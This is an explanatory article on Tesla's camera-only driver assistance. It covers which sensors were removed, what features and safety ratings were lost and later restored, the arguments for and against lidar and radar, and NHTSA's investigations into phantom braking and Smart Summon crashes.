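# Tesla Vision: Tesla's camera-only driving system and the dispute over lidar

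## Which sensors did Tesla remove, and which features did buyers lose?

Tesla Vision is Tesla's name for its camera-only driver assistance, which a human must watch at all times (Level 2 on the industry's automation scale). Tesla offers two versions. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. "Full Self-Driving", or FSD, can do much more, but Tesla sells it as "Supervised", and the driver stays responsible. In early 2021 a new Tesla had eight cameras, a forward-facing radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors in its bumpers. Tesla began leaving out the radar that May and the ultrasonic sensors in October 2022.

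Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that cameras and neural networks are enough for driving. He dismisses lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, as a "crutch". Most other developers of driverless cars, including the taxi operator Waymo, combine cameras with lidar and radar. Much of the disagreement is about what each kind of sensor measures and where it fails.

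### What the four sensors measure

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It is the only one of the four sensors that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to work that out from the picture. The picture gets worse in darkness, glare and fog, or when dirt or snow covers the lens.

Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. The echo returns at a slightly different frequency if the other object is moving towards or away from the car, so a single reading also gives relative speed. Radio waves pass through fog and rain that would obscure a camera's view. But an ordinary car radar can't tell precisely where an echo came from, especially how high up, and a stopped car in the lane can produce much the same echo as a metal sign above it.

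Ultrasonic sensors do the same job with sound, over a few metres. Sound is slow (about 343 metres a second), so the echo from a wall two metres away takes about 12 milliseconds, which cheap electronics can time easily. When Tesla dropped the sensors, the writer Brad Templeton explained in *Tesla removes ultrasonic sensors and disables parking features* (2022) that they give a very simple picture of whether something is there and how far away it is. They detect little about shape, which is why parking alarms often beep at things the car was not going to hit. They can also miss soft materials that absorb sound.

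Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, and it maps its surroundings as a detailed set of three-dimensional points. It costs more than a camera and cannot detect the colour of a traffic signal. Krisher (2021), in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, reported that Tesla's critics say lidar can handle darkness and bad weather. They are right about darkness but overstate how well it handles bad weather, since fog, heavy rain and snow scatter laser light too.

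Critics care so much about measured distance because a small error in reading a camera image can produce a large error in estimated distance. Suppose a camera has a focal length $f$ of 1,000 pixels, so that an object one metre wide and 1,000 metres away covers one pixel. A car of width $W$ at distance $Z$ then spans $w = fW/Z$ pixels, or 18 pixels for a car 1.8 m wide at 100 m. Software can rearrange the formula to estimate the distance, $Z = fW/w$. If it counts 17 pixels instead of 18, it puts the car at 105.9 m, and if it counts 19, at 94.7 m, so a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by 5 to 6 m. At 20 m the same car spans 90 pixels, and a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by only about 0.2 m. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a car five times as far away produces about 25 times the error. The method also depends on knowing the car's true width. If the software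 assumes 1.8 m but the car is really 1.9 m wide, the estimate at 100 m is off by more than 5 m even with a perfect pixel count.

A lidar pulse takes 667 nanoseconds to reach a car 100 m away and return. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm, whether the car is 20 m or 100 m away.

Tesla's networks judge distance from size, from motion between images, and from the views of several cameras. The example therefore illustrates the difficulty of the problem but is not evidence of how accurate Tesla's solution is.

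### When Tesla removed them

Tesla removed the sensors model by model and market by market. Electrek reported the first step in May 2021, and Motor Authority reported the extension to the larger Model S and Model X the next year. Tesla announced the end of the ultrasonic sensors in its *Tesla Vision Update* (2022), and Green Car Reports listed the first regions affected.

| Sensor | Models | Market | New cars lack it from |
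|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Model 3, Model Y | North America | May 2021 |
| Radar | Model S, Model X | North America | mid-February 2022 |
| Radar | All four | Most other regions | October 2022 at the latest |
| Ultrasonic sensors | Model 3, Model Y | North America, Europe, Middle East, Taiwan | October 2022 |
| Ultrasonic sensors | Model 3, Model Y | Elsewhere | The months after October 2022, as Tesla planned it |
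| Ultrasonic sensors | Model S, Model X | All | 2023 |

Owners of older cars could lose their radar as well. Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023) covers North American Model S cars from 2021 and 2022. A 2022 software release had already switched Autopilot and the active safety features on those cars from radar data to camera data. Tesla considered the radar "unnecessary" after that, and told technicians to unplug it, cap the cable and set the radar to "none" in the car's configuration. It allowed about eleven minutes for the job. Some owners objected, and a few persuaded their service centre to leave the radar connected, according to InsideEVs, but Tesla warned them that a later update would disable it anyway. The bulletin does not cover older Model 3 and Model Y cars, so it is not evidence of what happened to their radar.

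Tesla treated the ultrasonic sensors differently. It told Green Car Reports that it had no plans to switch them off in cars that already had them, and the parking features on those cars kept working.

### Radar: the lost features and the lost ratings

Buyers of the first cars without radar got a reduced Autopilot. Tesla capped Autosteer, which steers within the lane, at 75 mph and increased its minimum following distance. It also warned that two features might be off at delivery: Smart Summon, which brings the car to its owner across a car park, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers back when the car drifts dangerously out of its lane. Tesla promised to start lifting these restrictions within weeks.

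The speed limit took much longer. WhichCar gave it as 80 mph at the start of March 2022. Electrek (2022) later reported that the 75 mph cap lasted until May, but the earlier date seems more reliable because WhichCar was reporting Tesla's terms at the time. Templeton wrote that the limit had reached 85 mph by October 2022, still below the 90 mph allowed in cars with radar. Smart Summon must have come back before then, because Tesla listed it that month among the features that buyers were about to lose again.

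The change also cost Tesla several safety endorsements. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, uses check marks on its website to show which safety functions come as standard on each model. In late May 2021 it removed four of them for Model 3 and Model Y cars built after 27 April. Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA updates Tesla Model 3/Y safety feature listings after removal of radar* named the four:

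- forward collision warning
- lane departure warning
- crash imminent braking, which brakes when the driver does not
- dynamic brake support, which adds force when the driver brakes too gently

The magazine Consumer Reports then withdrew its "Top Pick" status, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, withdrew its "Top Safety Pick+". Both require working collision warning and automatic braking for their top awards.

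Tesla had briefed NHTSA on the change in production, but the agency shows a check mark only if it has verified the function itself or the maker reports that the car meets its criteria. The missing marks meant that nobody had yet confirmed that the camera versions worked, not that any car had failed a test. Still, buyers could not find out whether their new car would brake by itself. When Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* appeared, Tesla had not answered the magazine's question about whether it had delivered any cars without these functions.

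That article reported new IIHS tests in which a camera-only Model 3 earned the top rating, "superior", for avoiding or softening collisions with other vehicles, and the second-highest, "advanced", for pedestrians. An earlier Model 3 with radar had earned the same ratings. IMPO's *Tesla Model 3 Regains Top Safety Pick Designations* reports that both organisations restored the car's awards on 29 June 2021. On that day NHTSA's site again listed lane departure warning as standard, but not the other three functions.

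By December, after a software update, IIHS rated the camera-only versions of both models "superior" in both tests. Older cars with radar stayed at a lower rating, Carscoops reported. The Model Y received its own Top Safety Pick+ award that month, as Tesla announced in *Model Y Awarded IIHS Top Safety Pick+* (2021). The newer cars had newer software as well as fewer sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing radar. The tests do show that a Tesla without radar could still brake for an obstacle, but IIHS ran them on a track in daylight, so they don't measure performance in fog or glare.

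In May 2026 NHTSA announced that the 2026 Model Y built on or after 12 November 2025 was the first vehicle to pass four new driver-assistance tests, including automatic braking for pedestrians. It also passed the tests for the four functions that had lost their check marks five years earlier. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that dozens of cars from other makers have such features as standard, and that the tests do not assess FSD.

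### Ultrasonic sensors: two years of missing parking features

The second removal hit buyers harder. A Model 3 or Model Y without ultrasonic sensors arrived with four features missing or limited:

- Park Assist, which warns of nearby objects at under 5 mph
- Autopark, which steers the car into a parallel or perpendicular space
- Summon, which moves the car forwards or backwards from a phone
- Smart Summon

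Tesla said the features would be unavailable for "a short period" and would return once the camera versions performed as well as the old ones. It planned to replace the removed sensors with its occupancy network, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate which parts of the space around the car are occupied.

Templeton was puzzled that Tesla removed the sensors before the software to replace them was ready. He cited an estimate of about $114 per car for the twelve sensors and their wiring, or a little over $10 million a month at 90,000 cars a month. That is a modest saving for Tesla if the software was only months away, and to get it the company gave up a feature that buyers of mid-priced cars take for granted.

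Tesla restored Park Assist first, in March 2023, about five months after removing the sensors. Tesla North's *Tesla Vision Park Assist Launches for Cars without Ultrasonic Sensors* (2023) identified the update as version 2022.45.11. Tesla released the feature first to customers who had paid for the test version of FSD, then to a wider group in update 2023.6.9, as Notebookcheck reported.

The early tests were informal, mostly done by owners and video makers with tape measures. Tesla North's *Extensive Tesla Vision Park Assist Review* (2023) described one that began with a Model Y backing up to a garage wall. The display showed a gap of 13 inches, which matched the tape measure almost exactly. The tester then tried the feature outside with a fence and a colleague, and the overall verdict was that it needed "major work". Electrek's *Tesla rolls out vision-based park assist* was only slightly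 more favorable. Notebookcheck found that owners' results were inconsistent and reported problems with visibility. It later judged that the first camera version, on cars with Tesla's older, lower-resolution cameras, was worse than ultrasonic sensors at calculating distances and detecting obstacles. These were not controlled trials, but it is plausible that the cameras handle a big flat wall more easily than smaller or lower objects.

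This is partly because the cameras are positioned where they cannot see the strip of ground directly in front of the bumper, as Templeton noted. Software has to map that strip while it is still in view and then rely on the stored map, which works only if nothing moves into the strip afterwards. *Park Assist*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual, warns that kerbs and low barriers can pass into a blind spot where the car gives no alert. It also warns that the feature may miss thin objects and anything lower than about 20 cm, and may work badly in heavy rain, snow or fog. The manual covers cars with and without ultrasonic sensors, and some of these limits apply to both, so not all of them result from relying on cameras alone.

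Court-appointed experts in Germany were reportedly harsher, finding that the camera system often missed obstacles and did worse than competitors' cars. This account comes from OECD's *Tesla Vision Parking Assist AI Fails to Reliably Detect Obstacles* (2025), a machine-written summary of German press reports. Without the experts' measurements, it is weak evidence, though it fits with what the amateur testers saw.

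Buyers have had little success in such cases. In LG Regensburg (2026), the regional court dismissed the claim of a man who ordered a car for €46,870 in March 2022, when it would still have had ultrasonic sensors, and received it in December without them. (The published judgment shortens the make to "T.", but the details fit only Tesla.) Neither the order form nor the invoice mentioned ultrasonic sensors, so the court found that the seller had never owed him any and that he could not demand that the cameras match them. It also found his complaints about misjudged distances too vague, partly because one of his photographs came from a different car. The ruling leaves open how well the cameras measure distances. Four months earlier, in OLG Bamberg (2025), a case about a Model 3, an appeal court held that a buyer with a defective parking aid can recover at most the share of the price that the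 function represents, and cannot return the car.

Autopark did not return until March 2024, about 17 months after Tesla removed the sensors, and TechRadar's *Tesla finally rolls out new Autopark feature* reported that very few cars received it at first. The new version may have been an improvement. The original relied on ultrasonic sensors alone, could not detect painted lines and needed a parked car on either side of the space. The new one scans for spaces as the car rolls past and lets the driver choose one on the screen. An early user called it far better than the old version, though TechRadar said it was unclear whether it matched rival systems that use ultrasonic sensors.

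Smart Summon was the last feature to return, in early September 2024, under the name Actually Smart Summon. That was 23 months after Tesla announced a short transition. Dnistran (2024), in *Tesla ‘Actually Smart Summon’ Real-World Test*, quotes one tester who called it "80% magical, 20% awkward".

### The inquiry into Actually Smart Summon

On 6 January 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24033) of about 2.6 million cars, based on 16 crash reports.

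The agency closed it on 3 April 2026. In NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) it counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. Nobody was hurt, no airbag went off and no car needed towing. Owners had used the feature millions of times, so even at two million sessions the known incidents come to fewer than one in 12,000. (Some owners presumably scraped a bollard and told no one.)

Most of the impacts happened early in a session, often as the car backed out close to an obstacle or a kerb. The cars hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. NHTSA attributed the impacts to both the system and the person holding the phone, who could not see all of the car's surroundings in the app. Ultrasonic sensors are designed to detect low objects right beside the car, but the figures cannot show whether removing them contributed to the impacts. The inquiry included cars from as far back as 2016,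 many of which have the sensors, and NHTSA did not report results separately for cars with and without them.

In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. Each car kept driving through a snowy car park until it hit a parked vehicle. The app's video stream showed the blocked view both times, but the user did not stop the car.

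Tesla responded with six software updates. It released the first two on 15 January 2025, nine days after the inquiry opened, to improve the detection of blocked cameras. Two more followed on 20 and 30 January, to make the software miss snow or condensation on a lens less often. The fifth, on 6 February, addressed a case in which a car had driven into the barrier arm of a garage exit, and introduced a more detailed occupancy network. The sixth, on 20 November, added object detections from a separate neural network. All six went to cars already on the road, and none required a new sensor. NHTSA said it closed the case because the incidents were few and of low severity, and added that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

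## Why does Tesla say that cameras are enough?

Musk said that cameras could be enough before Tesla made camera-only cars. In an April 2017 TED talk quoted by Inverse, he said a car could be "superhuman with just cameras". But Teslas at that time also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and for the next four years lidar was the only sensor he argued against.

On an earnings call in February 2018, Musk called lidar a "crutch" that would lead companies to a "local maximum", a point where any small change makes things worse, even if a better solution exists further away. He meant that lidar might get a company to a decent driverless car quickly but leave it stuck there. Hawkins reported in *Elon Musk still doesn’t think LIDAR is necessary for fully driverless cars* that Musk still planned to reach full autonomy with cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Musk acknowledged that he might be wrong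 and "look like a fool".

He was harsher in April 2019 at Autonomy Day, a Tesla event for investors. According to *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019), he called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that companies relying on it were "doomed" and would all drop it eventually. He made an exception for spacecraft, since his rocket company SpaceX had built its own lidar for docking with the International Space Station. Leftlane News' *Tesla* reported that the company would still use radar for depth perception, along with ultrasonic sensors and estimates from the cameras.

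Two years later Musk turned against radar too. *Tesla All-In For Computer Vision* quotes his tweet of 10 April 2021: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He chose vision, which he said was more precise. Tesla began leaving out the radar the next month.

In August 2025, Musk applied the same argument to lidar. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had asked why anyone would leave out a sensor that now cost $500. Musk replied that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", as Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous* reported. He added that this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. That was false. As Futurism pointed out, Waymo was already testing on highways, though not yet with paying passengers.

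Musk had gone from calling lidar unnecessary, and so a waste of money, to calling it dangerous. The second claim is much stronger because it implies that lidar would make the car worse even if it were free.

### Driving with eyes and a brain

Musk's oldest argument is that roads are designed for people, who drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be able to drive on them too. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work until 2022, told a conference in 2021 that the "big question" was whether neural networks could judge depth and speed as people do, and that the answer was "an unequivocal yes", according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

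Human drivers prove that driving by sight is possible, but not that a given camera and computer can manage it. Each pixel near the centre of the image from the previous section's example camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, covers about 3.4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while a person with normal sight can make out details of about one arcminute. Better cameras can close that gap, but the brain is harder to match. Templeton wrote in Brad Ideas' *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* that computers have nowhere near the brain's power, and that engineers usually make up for this by giving machines abilities that people lack.

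CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* describes slides in which Karpathy made a better version of the argument, based on human drivers' slow reactions and wandering attention. The slides listed a reaction time of 250 milliseconds for people and well under 100 for computers. At 70 mph, reacting 150 milliseconds sooner shortens the stopping distance by nearly 5 m. A car that sees no better than a person could therefore still drive more safely.

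Cameras would still have trouble in the dark. In October 2026 Tesla extended the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. Musk said the main problem at night was pets, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). People run over cats at night too, so Musk is aiming for better than human performance, and the comparison with human eyes is no evidence that cameras can achieve it. Lambert argued that lidar solves the problem because it supplies its own light. That would help with the lack of contrast, but a kitten is a small target and dark fur reflects little laser light, so even a lidar might detect it late.

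### If vision is solved, what does lidar add?

At Autonomy Day, Karpathy called lidar a shortcut that gives developers a false sense of progress, as Morris reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree*. Every driverless car needs software that understands camera images, if only to read traffic lights. Lidar gives a team an impressive map of obstacles early on, but the team still has to build that software, which is the harder job. Musk concluded of lidar that "once you've solved vision it's worthless".

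The premise is sound, and Templeton says almost everyone in the field accepts it. The conclusion depends on what "solved" means. Suppose a camera system misses one obstacle in 100,000, and lidar detects 99 of every 100 that the cameras miss. Together they miss one in 10 million. Lidar becomes worthless only when the cameras' misses are too rare to matter, or when lidar misses the same obstacles.

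Templeton thinks computer vision will probably be reliable enough to "bet one's life on" one day. He thinks most of Tesla's rivals expect this too, but they disagree with Tesla about when. When he wrote in 2022, lidar could already detect many kinds of obstacle that reliably, and nobody knew when cameras would.

Karpathy also objected to the detailed maps that rivals combine with lidar. A company has to scan every street in advance, mark the lanes and traffic lights, and keep the map up to date, which he called "unscalable". That may be a good reason to avoid depending on maps, but lidar doesn't require them, since a car can use a laser to measure its distance to a lorry on a street that nobody has mapped.

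### How the occupancy network estimates distance

To rely on cameras alone, Tesla has to work out distance from images. Its main tool for this in 2022 was the occupancy network, which Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, explained to other researchers. Ashok Elluswamy worked on Autopilot and later became Tesla's vice president of AI.

Tesla had tried two simpler methods. One labelled each pixel as drivable or not, but a few pixels near the horizon cover a long stretch of road, so small mistakes in the image became large ones on the ground. The other estimated the depth of every pixel. This worked at short range, but straight walls further away came out wavy, and each camera produced a separate depth map that was hard to combine with the others.

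The occupancy network instead divides the space around the car into small blocks, called voxels, and estimates whether something fills each one. It works like this:

1. Software corrects the eight camera images for lens distortion and for differences between individual cars.
2. An image network converts each picture into features, which are lists of numbers describing what is in each part of it.
3. For each position in space, the network forms a query from the position's coordinates and compares it with the features from all eight cameras. It gives the most weight to the features that match best, a technique called attention. The result is a coarse three-dimensional grid.
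4. The network lines up the grids from several recent moments, so that it can use movement as well.
5. It refines the grid and gives each voxel a probability of being occupied and an estimate of how its contents are moving.

The car's computer did all this in about 10 milliseconds, less than the 28 milliseconds between camera frames. The distance to an obstacle is the distance to the nearest voxel that is probably full.

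With the occupancy network, the car can avoid an object without recognising it. Elluswamy described a pickup truck that looked like a fence. Tesla's older network for moving objects correctly identified the truck on the highway, but stopped classing it as a vehicle after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. The occupancy network just marks the space as full. It can also guess where a kerb runs behind a parked car, where a lidar pulse could not reach.

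The network gets its distances from patterns it learned in training, and movement is one of the most useful clues. Suppose the car drives 10 m towards a stopped vehicle, whose image grows from 18 to 20 pixels wide. The width of the image is inversely proportional to distance, so the remaining distance is

$$Z = 10 \times \frac{18}{20-18} = 90 \text{ m}.$$

This works without knowing the vehicle's actual width. But if the software counts 21 pixels instead of 20, it estimates 60 m. A real network combines many points and frames and should do far better, but distant objects remain the hardest to locate.

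Elluswamy also described a way to check the predicted scene during training. Software generates the image a camera would have recorded if the prediction were right, and compares it with a real image it had set aside. This exposes errors that would change the image, but it is less useful for something like a blank wall, which can look almost the same at several distances.

### Karpathy's evidence for dropping radar

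Karpathy gave Tesla's fullest public defence of removing radar at the 2021 conference, about three weeks after the first cars without it shipped. He said that vision had become perhaps 100 times better than radar, and that radar was now mostly adding noise.

To train the new network, Tesla collected a million ten-second videos (1.5 petabytes) containing six billion objects labelled with their depth and velocity. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports that engineers wrote 221 "triggers", rules that picked out useful situations from customers' driving. They then ran the network in "shadow mode", in which it made predictions in customers' cars without controlling them. Engineers looked for its mistakes, added similar examples to the data and retrained it, repeating this process seven times.

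Karpathy compared the new network with the older system, which combined cameras and radar. *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, lists three cases:

- **Hard braking.** When the car ahead braked hard, the radar repeatedly lost it and found it again, which made Tesla's own braking jerky.
- **Overpasses.** The radar picked up bridges as stationary obstacles, and the car slowed down for nothing. Yoney (2021), in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*, attributes this to radar's poor vertical resolution.
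- **A stopped vehicle.** The old system detected it at 110 m, while the new one began slowing at 180 m.

The last difference is large. A car going 70 mph has to brake uncomfortably hard, at about 4.5 m/s², to stop within 110 m, but at only 2.7 m/s² to stop within 180 m.

These examples are good evidence that the new system beat the old one, but weaker evidence against radar, because Tesla had changed the network and the training data as well as the sensors. A fairer test would have run the new network with and without radar. Karpathy also reported better overall precision (the share of detections that are real) and recall (the share of real objects detected), but he was again comparing the new system with the old one.

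It was also too early to compare crash rates. The notes list one crash per 5 million miles for the old system but no rate for the new one, which had driven 1.7 million miles on Autopilot. If the new system were exactly as safe as the old one, it would have had a 71% chance of driving that far without a crash.

### What should a car do when its sensors disagree?

Musk's question about which sensor to believe has a standard answer when both are measuring the same thing: believe each in proportion to its precision. Suppose the camera system puts a car at 106 m with a typical error of 6 m, and radar puts it at 100 m with a typical error of 0.5 m. The usual method weights each reading by one over the square of its error:

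$$Z = \frac{106/6^2 + 100/0.5^2}{1/6^2 + 1/0.5^2} \approx 100.04 \text{ m}$$

The combined estimate has a typical error of 0.498 m, slightly less than radar alone and one-twelfth that of the camera, so the disagreement between the sensors does no harm. This assumes that their errors are independent and that the software uses the correct size for each.

An overpass violates the second assumption. The radar might measure the distance to the overpass almost perfectly, but the overpass is not in the car's way. Averaging that distance with the camera's reading would be meaningless because the two sensors are measuring different things, so the software has to decide whether there is an obstacle at all.

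Simple rules for this involve a trade-off. The table uses made-up error rates and assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently.

| The car brakes when | Real obstacles missed | False alarms per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects something | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| The radar detects something | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Either does | 1 in 100,000 | 1,100 |
| Both do | 1 in 91 | Almost none |

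Braking when either sensor detects something cuts misses a hundredfold compared with the camera alone, but it multiplies false alarms by eleven. The false alarms are the strongest part of Musk's case, because sudden braking on a highway is dangerous too, and drivers who get too many false alarms stop trusting the system.

Better software would take the car's surroundings into account. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead, and radar always detects one. If one bridge in ten produces a false echo, an echo near a bridge means only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real vehicle. If the false echo rate on an open road is 1 in 10,000, the same echo there means about a 1 in 11 chance, and the car should probably slow down and check again.

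A second sensor can make the car's decisions worse on average only if the software has inaccurate error rates for its sensors, because with accurate ones it can always ignore the extra sensor. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), which is otherwise hostile to Musk, concedes that poorly combined sensors add noise. It also quotes the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, who replied to Musk that every sensor has some error and that combining them reduces it. Jesse Levinson, co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, told Templeton that more sensors mean more work and more noise, but that good engineering can deal with both.

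How the sensors' data is combined also matters. In one common approach, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and another program tries to match the lists. The lists leave out much of the detail that would show whether two entries are the same object. The chip maker Qualcomm (2020) described combining camera and radar data before either sensor's software produces a list. A network can then learn, for instance, that strong radar echoes and images of bridges often occur together.

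Even without radar, Tesla's eight cameras can produce conflicting results, and several of Karpathy's triggers checked for this. Others checked for conflicts between the cameras and the radar, which often pointed to a mistake worth fixing. A car with only one kind of sensor can't make this second check, and IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* identified this lack of redundancy as the reason Tesla's choice was controversial.

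### What a fleet of millions is worth

Cameras are cheap enough to put in every Tesla, so millions of customers' cars can supply training data. Karpathy argued that a large fleet gathering data matters more than extra sensors. The fleet gives Tesla an advantage over companies with a few thousand cars, but its main contribution was finding rare events, not recording more hours of video. A million ten-second videos come to less than 2,800 hours, which one car driving eight hours a day could record in a year. That car could not record the same variety of scenes, such as tunnel exits, clouds of dust, and cars with odd things tied to the roof.

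Tesla also hoped that cheap hardware would let it turn cars already on the road into driverless ones with a software update. At Autonomy Day, Musk said every Tesla then in production had all the hardware it needed. In 2026 he acknowledged that cars with the computer used at the time, Hardware 3, cannot run FSD without supervision, because that computer has one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. Teslarati reported that Tesla was offering these owners discounted trade-ins, a reduced version of the software, or a retrofit with a new computer and new cameras. Their cars can still supply video, so Tesla's argument about data still holds, but a software update alone cannot make cars of that generation driverless.

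### The cost of extra sensors

Karpathy said in a 2022 interview that every sensor needs a supplier, a place on the production line, calibration and its own software, and that all of this has to change whenever the part does. He thought the benefit of radar and lidar no longer justified the trouble, and predicted that other companies would come to agree.

The price of lidar is a weaker argument against it than it used to be. Templeton estimates that each dollar of parts adds two to five dollars to a car's list price. By that rule, the $500 lidar that Khosrowshahi mentioned would add $1,000 to $2,500. Tesla opened orders for the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, at $29,990 in November 2026, so one lidar would raise the price by 3% to 8%. That is a lot for a carmaker, and a car could need several lidars to cover every direction. But a robotaxi spreads the expense over many more journeys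 than a private car. If it carried $5,000 of extra sensors for 200,000 miles, they would cost 2.5 cents a mile.

The cost of engineering time is harder to estimate. In 2022, before Tesla had any robotaxis, Templeton replied to Karpathy that a simpler system is only simpler if it works. He wrote that making cameras alone reliable enough was so much work that nobody had yet done it.

### Radar and lidar inside Tesla

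Electrek wrote that Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar and that he overruled them. The article doesn't name the engineers or give their reasons, so it is weak evidence about who was right.

In private messages in May 2021, Musk told Electrek's editor that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar, because radar now made the combined signal worse. He added that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. The editor sent him examples and got no reply. The messages weaken any claim that combining sensors is dangerous in principle, since Musk's objection, in 2021 at least, was to the radar that Tesla had.

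Tesla later developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, according to TeslaMagz. Musk said it couldn't compare with cameras, "so we turned it off". Tesla tried the better radar and didn't find it useful, which is the closest thing to an answer to his earlier message. But he gave no measurements, and a sensor that is much worse than a camera overall can still be valuable in fog.

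Tesla also kept using radar to develop the software that replaced it. When it labelled its million videos, it used radar data to check the distances and speeds that its networks had estimated. *Tesla Vision* lists lidar among the sensors used for this, although TechTalks, reporting on the same talk, mentions only radar. Checking cameras against a more accurate instrument during development is consistent with selling cars without it, but it does mean that Tesla trusted combined sensors enough to train its networks on the results. Karpathy said that software working on a recording has time to look ahead, go back and do the job "calmly", with people correcting its mistakes, while a moving car has to decide at once.

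## Did Tesla's driver assistance get worse without radar?

Karpathy blamed radar for making Teslas slow down for bridges, so removing it should have reduced phantom braking, in which the driving system suddenly slows the car when nothing is in the way. Within a year of the change, complaints about phantom braking had multiplied. NHTSA has since investigated camera-only driving twice, once for phantom braking and once for crashes in which the cameras could not see properly and the car did not warn the driver in time.

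### The surge in complaints

The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022) counted 34 complaints to NHTSA over 22 months and then 107 in the next three, a rise from about 1.5 a month to 36. NHTSA received roughly 250 more in the two weeks after that article, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022). On 16 February 2022, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22002) of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, and it eventually covered 695,000 of them.

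| Date | Complaints NHTSA had received |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | 314 |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

The May figure comes from NHTSA's (2022) letter asking Tesla for data. The others come from NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the summary that closed the case. Tesla's own records contained 25,731 incidents, about 22 for every complaint to the agency. NHTSA also listed 3,547 distinct cars. If all the reports came from those cars, then half a percent of the cars under investigation had reported incidents, averaging about seven each.

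The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. Some owners reported larger drops. One told NHTSA that a car had gone from 50 mph to a near-stop, apparently because of a large truck, and another told the Post that his Model Y had suddenly slowed from about 70 mph to 40 with no visible hazard. About a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways in situations such as an oncoming truck.

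The Post attributed the slowdowns to automatic emergency braking. NHTSA later concluded that the two were separate, because the slowdowns happened only with cruise control, Autopilot or FSD switched on. Emergency braking works all the time and comes with a warning sound.

### Was the missing radar to blame?

NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. It did not publish the data or say how close the match was.

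The timing of the complaints makes it less clear that removing radar caused them. Tesla began leaving out radar in May 2021, but NHTSA dates the rise in complaints to November. In late October, Tesla had recalled a version of its FSD software because an update made the emergency braking react to hazards that weren't there. Owners could also find out where to complain from the recall and the news reports. NHTSA received 444 complaints in the 11 weeks after it opened the case, more than it had received in all the time before.

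Cars with radar also braked for no reason. Ben Morris, an owner quoted by The Washington Post, said his 2017 Model X did so very rarely, while his camera-only 2021 Model Y did it every day. This is the most direct before-and-after comparison from an owner, but he mostly drove the newer car on two-lane highways, where the problem was most common, and the two cars had different software. Complaints about Teslas also far outnumbered those about other makes, most of which relied on radar. But nobody can turn those complaints into rates without knowing how many miles owners drove with these systems on.

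The Model 3 earned the same IIHS ratings with and without radar, but a car that brakes too readily can still do well on a test with real obstacles, so the ratings don't settle the question either. The Model Y can't be compared this way because IIHS never tested one with radar, according to Teslarati.

NHTSA could have made a much better comparison by calculating the rate of false braking per mile for 2021 model-year cars built with and without radar. The agency asked Tesla for each car's build date, software version and miles driven with the system on, but its closing summary contains no such comparison.

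Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that phantom braking happens when developers set the decision threshold badly. The threshold is how confident the software must be that something is there before it brakes. He added that a car with only one type of sensor lacks a cross-check. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a shadow makes the camera network 65% confident that there is an obstacle. The car brakes, whereas a radar that found nothing at that spot could have given the software a reason not to brake.

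This evidence suggests that removing radar probably made phantom braking worse for a time. It can't show how much of the increase came from the missing sensor and how much from new software that Tesla released before it was ready.

### Why NHTSA closed the case

Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to address the unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The drop is so large that the software very likely improved, without Tesla putting radar back. Some owners may also have stopped reporting the braking, or stopped using cruise control, as one told the Inquirer he had.

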